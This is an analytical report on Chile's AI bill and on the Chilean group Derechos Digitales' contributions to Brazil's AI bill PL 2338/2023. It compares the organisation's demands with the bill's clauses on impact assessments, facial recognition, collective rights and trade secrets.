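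The chatbot example is weak because article 6 of the bill classifies uses of AI, so the two chatbots could fall into different classes. The argument applies better to the company that makes the underlying model, which can't predict everything customers will do with it.

Their criticisms of the drafting are harder to dismiss. The bill defines emotion-recognition systems but never mentions them again. Article 1 commits the state to promoting AI, but no later article explains how. The data protection agency would get broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. These problems remain even though the Chamber has already cut the bill from 32 permanent articles to 18 and removed a technical council.

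Instead of using risk classes, the scholars would amend each sector's laws where they have gaps and set minimum technical standards for building and training models. Courts would decide on compensation. The law would presume that a developer certified under a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, had taken due care. They argue that companies would then know what the law requires of them, and that injured people would have a way to get compensation, which the bill's risk classes don't provide.

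But this would do little about harms that are too small to sue over. The scholars themselves note that digital harm often consists of small losses spread across many people, and that in such cases generally nobody has standing to sue and no single claim is worth much. If a company's hiring software wrongly marked down thousands of applicants, few would find out, and those who did would have to overcome the presumption that the developer had been careful. A regulator that could inspect the software would help them more than a court would.

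Some academics opposed a new regulator well before Boric's bill. At a hearing on the 2023 motion, Acuña (2023), a computer scientist at the Universidad de Santiago, argued against a supervisory commission (*Sesión Comisión Futuro, Ciencias, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación*).

### Where they disagree

Derechos Digitales and the Universidad Católica scholars take similar positions on government AI. Amunátegui and colleagues want the state to register its AI systems and have them audited before using them to distribute benefits or make decisions. They are stricter with the state than with companies because the state is harder to hold liable. Anyone with an interest could request the audit reports, and people would have a right to understandable reasons for decisions about them. Derechos Digitales also wants disclosure and prior assessment, but its assessments would examine the effect on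 human rights, while the scholars' audits would mainly test whether a system meets technical standards.

They also share a dislike of ethical principles without legal force and of laws that try to do too much. Camacho calls the failed 2021 platform bill "maximalist" and criticises legislators for drafting it without advice from civil society, academia or companies. The scholars call the aims of the AI bill "maximalist" too. Camacho doesn't extend her criticism to that bill, which had far more consultation.

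The scholars and Derechos Digitales disagree most sharply over bans. The scholars would remove the risk classes and the penalties that go with them. The ban on live biometric identification depends on the highest class, so it would disappear unless legislators put it in another law. Derechos Digitales opposes facial recognition in public spaces, so it would probably find even the existing ban too weak.

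The scholars and Lincolao clearly want private companies to face fewer controls before a product reaches the market. Derechos Digitales' position is less clear. It wants companies to be accountable for human rights, but it hasn't published a proposal for what Chilean law should require of, for example, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans.

No published response from the organisation to the government's change of course could be found by 7 December 2026. Camacho's brief, which came out before Lincolao announced the amendment, offers another reason why Chile might avoid strict rules. She writes that the United States uses tariffs to press countries not to regulate its large technology companies. She was writing about platforms, and there is no evidence that such pressure influenced the amendment.

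In a column for Derechos Digitales, Nicole Solano rejects fear as a guide to policy, as does the minister, Lincolao. But Solano wants more democratic control of AI, while Lincolao wants more room to experiment. The column was not a reply to the minister, whose call to leave fear out of the debate was reported two days later.

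## Its part in Brazil's AI bill

Derechos Digitales contributed three times to the jurists' commission that drafted PL 2338/2023, all within a month in 2022. Several clauses of the bill as filed resemble the organisation's requests, but other participants had made most of the same requests, and the clause closest to its wording probably comes from Brazil's data protection law. On trade secrets, the bill goes against one of the organisation's firmest demands.

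### Two talks and a written submission

Jamila Venturini, the organisation's co-director, testified by video on 12 May 2022 in a hearing on bias and discrimination, the seventh of 12 panels. According to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), she began by saying that governments across Latin America were promoting AI by buying it, often through direct deals with companies instead of open tenders.

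Her two examples were Alerta Niñez, Chile's child risk index, and Auxílio Emergencial, Brazil's pandemic cash benefit. She objected that Alerta Niñez used data about families in social programmes, so its design left out the rich and directed state surveillance at the poor. That is probably an overstatement, because the model also used school records. She said automation had shut people out of Auxílio Emergencial if they lacked documents or digital access, had difficulty going to court, or had outdated or mistaken records.

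Venturini wanted human-rights impact assessments to be compulsory before any public body used AI. She also wanted moratoriums on products whose makers couldn't show they were safe and tested, and she cited a call by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, for a moratorium on facial recognition. She argued that the law's definition of AI should take account of automated systems that don't learn from data, since these also make government decisions harder to understand. Finally, she asked for the commission to have more time.

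María Paz Canales, then the organisation's global policy adviser, spoke on 9 June at the commission's international seminar. Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records her talk only in a rough simultaneous translation, so her exact words are uncertain. She showed a chart comparing sets of ethical principles for AI and argued that they varied too much to guide legislators, who should start from human rights. She called for the people affected to take part in designing systems, and for independent supervision, clear liability and bans on systems incompatible with fundamental rights. She also argued that adopting AI should not be a goal in itself.

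That morning Senator Eduardo Gomes had announced that the commission would get another 120 days. Venturini had asked for an extension four weeks earlier, but Gomes attributed the decision to a request from the commission's president, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva. The extension isn't enough to show that Venturini's request had any influence, and the same caution applies to any requests the bill met.

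Derechos Digitales e-mailed its written submission to the Senate the next day, Friday 10 June 2022. The Senate's copy also shows the date it was printed, 17 June.

### What the submission asked for

The submission runs to 12 pages and responds to the three earlier bills that the commission had to replace. Derechos Digitales (2022) argued that ethics alone could not balance rights against economic development, and that the bills' language favoured business. Its main demands, with its reasons, were:

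- Human-rights impact assessments should be compulsory at least for every project with state support, from the design stage onwards. Governments had often bought systems without any guarantee that they had considered less harmful options.
- Affected groups should take part in these assessments, in person as well as online, because technology policy had historically excluded many of them.
- Public bodies should evaluate their systems regularly and publish the results, including any abuses and the reasons for continuing. The case studies had found no consistent practice of this kind.
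- Trade secrecy should not prevent audits or stop people from understanding how a system works, since automated decisions can be biased and access to information is a right.
- People should be able to defend their rights collectively, as they can under article 22 of Brazil's data protection law.
- The law should prohibit types of AI that violate fundamental rights.
- The commission should publish its draft for comment, so that people could respond to a specific text.

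It also wanted rules on human oversight, security and explanations for citizens, and raised the possibility of rules on civil liability.

Derechos Digitales criticised the three bills for ignoring what it called an international consensus on limiting facial recognition, and cited an open letter in which more than 40 organisations called for a total ban on the technology in public security. It did not call for a ban itself, but gave the commission of jurists a choice between a general law that explicitly left some systems out and a law with specific limits for each use. It said the jurists should add members, take more time and hold new consultations before writing any rules for public security.

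Derechos Digitales worried that a vague law would legitimise technologies that Brazilians were still debating. The concern was reasonable, but leaving police systems out of the law would also have left them without new limits during that debate.

In its submission, Derechos Digitales accepted that promoting innovation was a legitimate aim during an economic crisis in a country that mostly exported raw materials, but argued that true innovation improves people's lives while respecting their rights. This definition avoids the conflict between promoting innovation and requiring assessments, because a useful and harmless system can still be delayed or never released if the assessment costs too much.

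### Who spoke to the commission

In February 2022 more than 50 civil society organisations complained to the Senate's president that the commission included no Black or Indigenous jurists. Reports at the time described the public hearings as partly a response to the complaint. The commission later wrote that the hearings had brought together people from different sectors, regions, races and genders.

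García and Venturini (2024) tested that claim, as far as the records allowed, in *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*. They built a database of everyone who spoke at the hearings or the seminar, or who wrote in. They used the sectors that Senate staff had assigned to the written contributions and classified the speakers in the same way. They then sorted all the entries again by the interests each organisation represented, to separate individual companies from business associations. A speaker with two affiliations could be counted twice, so there are slightly more entries than people.

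| Sector | Hearings | Seminar | Written contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 19 | 5 | 37 | 61 |
| Academia | 26 | 11 | 13 | 50 |
| Civil society | 13 | 6 | 19 | 38 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Government | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| All | 63 | 26 | 105 | 194 |

The private sector was best represented in the written contributions, which anyone could submit. Associations sent 32 of its 37 contributions, on behalf of banks, insurers, software firms and others. Civil society sent 19, only four of them from groups whose work went beyond technology, and no trade union sent any. Academics were the largest group at the hearings, where the commission chose the speakers. São Paulo institutions supplied 20 of the 50 entries for which the study gives a Brazilian city.

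García and Venturini conclude that civil society was under-represented and that groups, especially those outside the technology field, need money, notice and encouragement as well as an opportunity to take part. They recommend that the Senate publish structured data on participants, because the claims about race and gender couldn't be checked without official figures. They also give the Senate some credit, since there were few government speakers and the organisers seemed willing to listen.

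The counts are useful, but they measure attendance rather than influence. The study doesn't say what share for civil society would have been fair, or analyse what the business associations asked for. Its explanation that companies had more staff and money to spend is plausible, though the authors acknowledge that this is an assumption. The "individuals" category is also unreliable, because most of those people belonged to institutions.

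Both authors work for Derechos Digitales, and one of them, Venturini, had testified at the hearings. The article gives their affiliation but doesn't appear to mention the organisation's part in the process. The organisation accounted for only three of the 194 entries, so it could hardly have distorted the totals. Still, it has an interest in the conclusion that groups like it need more support, and the article cites the organisation's emergency fund as a partial remedy.

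The seminar figures support its complaint that the Global South has little say. Thirteen of the 26 speakers came from the United States, 11 from Europe, one from Africa and none from Asia. The only speaker from Latin America outside Brazil must have been Canales.

### Coalizão Direitos na Rede

Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent the commission its own contribution on 30 June 2022. Derechos Digitales is not among the 51 members listed at the end, but two of those members, InternetLab and the surveillance research network Lavits, were its partners on the two Brazilian case studies. Venturini also belongs to Lavits. The list shows the coalition's membership only as of June 2022. Whether Derechos Digitales joined later, or signed any of the coalition's texts on the bill from 2023 to 2025, has not been checked.

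The coalition and Derechos Digitales both wanted binding duties, human-rights impact assessments and public participation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) was more specific about bans, naming five uses to prohibit: facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring. It recommended an impact assessment at five points, including at the start of design, before purchase and after any substantial change.

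The coalition was also more accommodating to developers. It accepted that companies could protect trade secrets when they published an assessment. It wanted a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works that AI training depends on, and argued that this does authors no harm. In 2026 Lucía Camacho of Derechos Digitales complained that Chilean law failed to protect artists whose work companies use in this way. The two positions concern different countries and are four years apart, but they show why the coalition's texts can't be treated as the organisation's own views.

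### Following the demands into the bill

The jurists delivered their report and draft on 6 December 2022. Pacheco (2023) presented their text to the Senate the following May as *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. In the bill's justification, he thanks the jurists and Senate staff by name but doesn't name any of the people or organisations that gave evidence. A citation of Derechos Digitales is most likely to be in the jurists' own report, which has more than 900 pages and has not been checked.

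A comparison of the demands with the bill gives a mixed result:

| What Derechos Digitales wanted | The bill as filed | Others who raised it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory impact assessments | Required for high-risk systems (articles 22 to 26) | The coalition; Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar at the seminar |
| Limits on facial recognition | Strict conditions on live use by police in public (article 15) | The coalition; Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former German constitutional judge |
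| A definition that takes in systems that don't learn | Includes systems based on logic (article 4) | Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley |
| Collective defence of rights | Allowed (article 6) | Not in the coalition's contribution |
| No trade-secret barrier to audits | Trade secrets limit what the public sees (articles 26 and 43) | The coalition, in part |

**Impact assessments** were already on the commission's agenda when Venturini testified for Derechos Digitales on 12 May. A panel covering them was scheduled for the next day, and UNESCO's 193 member states had endorsed them in 2021. Derechos Digitales wanted an assessment for every state-supported project, whereas article 22 of the bill requires one for every high-risk system. The bill therefore covers private systems that the organisation's minimum demand would have left out, but exempts government systems in lower risk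 classes. The supplier makes the first classification, which the supervisory authority can change.

The bill includes a weaker form of participation. Under article 25, the public takes part when a company updates its assessment, but a simplified consultation is enough. The rules for government are stronger. Before using a high-risk system, a public body would have to hold a consultation and a hearing, and it would have to stop using the system if it could neither remove nor substantially reduce the risks. It would also publish the preliminary assessment of every system, whatever its risk class. This comes close to the algorithmic transparency Derechos Digitales wanted, but nothing in the wording links it specifically to the organization's submission.

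Article 15 lets police use facial recognition to identify people continuously and at a distance in public spaces only if a specific federal law allows it and a judge authorises it in connection with an individual criminal case. Until Congress passed such a law, the effect would be much like the moratorium Venturini had mentioned. The permitted purposes are fairly broad, however. They include finding missing people, catching someone in the act and prosecuting any crime with a maximum prison sentence of more than two years, which includes ordinary theft. The jurists stopped short of the ban that the coalition and Hoffmann-Riem had wanted.

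**Collective defence of rights** is the area where Derechos Digitales is most likely to have influenced the bill directly. The organisation asked the jurists to follow article 22 of the data protection law, and article 6 of the bill repeats most of that article's wording. The coalition's contribution contains no such request. But the jurists included data protection specialists who would have known the article anyway, and another of the 102 written contributions may have suggested it. The match therefore shows little more than that the request was compatible with the jurists' thinking.

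The clearest defeat was over trade secrets. Article 26 of the bill makes the conclusions of impact assessments public, but protects industrial and commercial secrets. This kind of secrecy had obstructed researchers looking into IBM's software in Colombia. The supervisory authority could still investigate a system and demand information from public bodies, so the article limits public scrutiny more than official scrutiny.

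The request for a consultation on the draft also seems to have failed. Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists the hearings, the written contributions and the seminar, but no consultation on the finished draft. Thiago Sombra, one of the jurists, expected further discussion and changes in Congress.

Its research could also have reached the draft through Mariana Valente, one of the 18 jurists, who co-wrote the Auxílio Emergencial study that InternetLab and Derechos Digitales published in 2022. She also coordinated one of the commission's five thematic groups. Article 21 would entitle people to have an official explain and review a decision by a high-risk government system. Rejected applicants for Auxílio Emergencial had lacked such explanation and review.

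That connection makes influence plausible but doesn't prove it. Valente brought her own expertise, and the bill's description of high-risk benefit systems closely follows the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The coalition had a similar connection through Bruno Bioni, who coordinated another of the groups and was a founder of Data Privacy Brasil, whose research association was a coalition member.

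### The case for a lighter law

The main alternative was PL 21/2020, a ten-article bill of general principles that the Chamber of Deputies had passed in September 2021 under an urgent procedure. Villas Bôas Cueva told the seminar that the bill's supporters feared the state would stifle a technology that was still taking shape, according to the Senado Federal's minutes. They left out absolute bans and a fixed list of high-risk uses because they thought sector regulators and industry could better follow how the risks developed. Under the bill, several agencies would share supervision, and injured people would generally have to prove fault.

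The argument about timing still holds up fairly well. The jurists finished their draft days after ChatGPT's release, and a list of risky uses written in 2022 was bound to need revision. PL 2338/2023 partly deals with this by letting the authority update the list after a public consultation. The case for making victims prove fault is weaker. Someone refused a loan by software usually can't see how the software works, so the company can show what happened much more easily. The bill makes suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable without proof of fault, and for other systems it presumes fault unless they show otherwise.

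The jurists also made concessions to developers. The bill provides for regulatory sandboxes, allows simpler requirements for small firms and start-ups, and includes a copyright exception for text and data mining. It treats rights and innovation as compatible, and according to its justification, clear rules would give companies legal certainty.

The Senate narrowed some of the rights before passing the bill in December 2024. As filed, the bill let anyone affected by an AI system ask for an explanation, and let people contest a decision or request human review if it significantly affected them. The Senate's version reserves these rights for people affected by high-risk systems. Companies would have fewer requests to answer, but a person harmed by a wrongly classified system would have to get its classification changed before using these rights. Who sought this change, and what else senators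 gave up to reach agreement that month, has not been checked.

Derechos Digitales discussed the bill again in the remarks on lobbying in its March 2026 submission to the Organization of American States. Its other statements on PL 2338/2023 since 2023 and the latest draft in the Chamber were not checked for this report.
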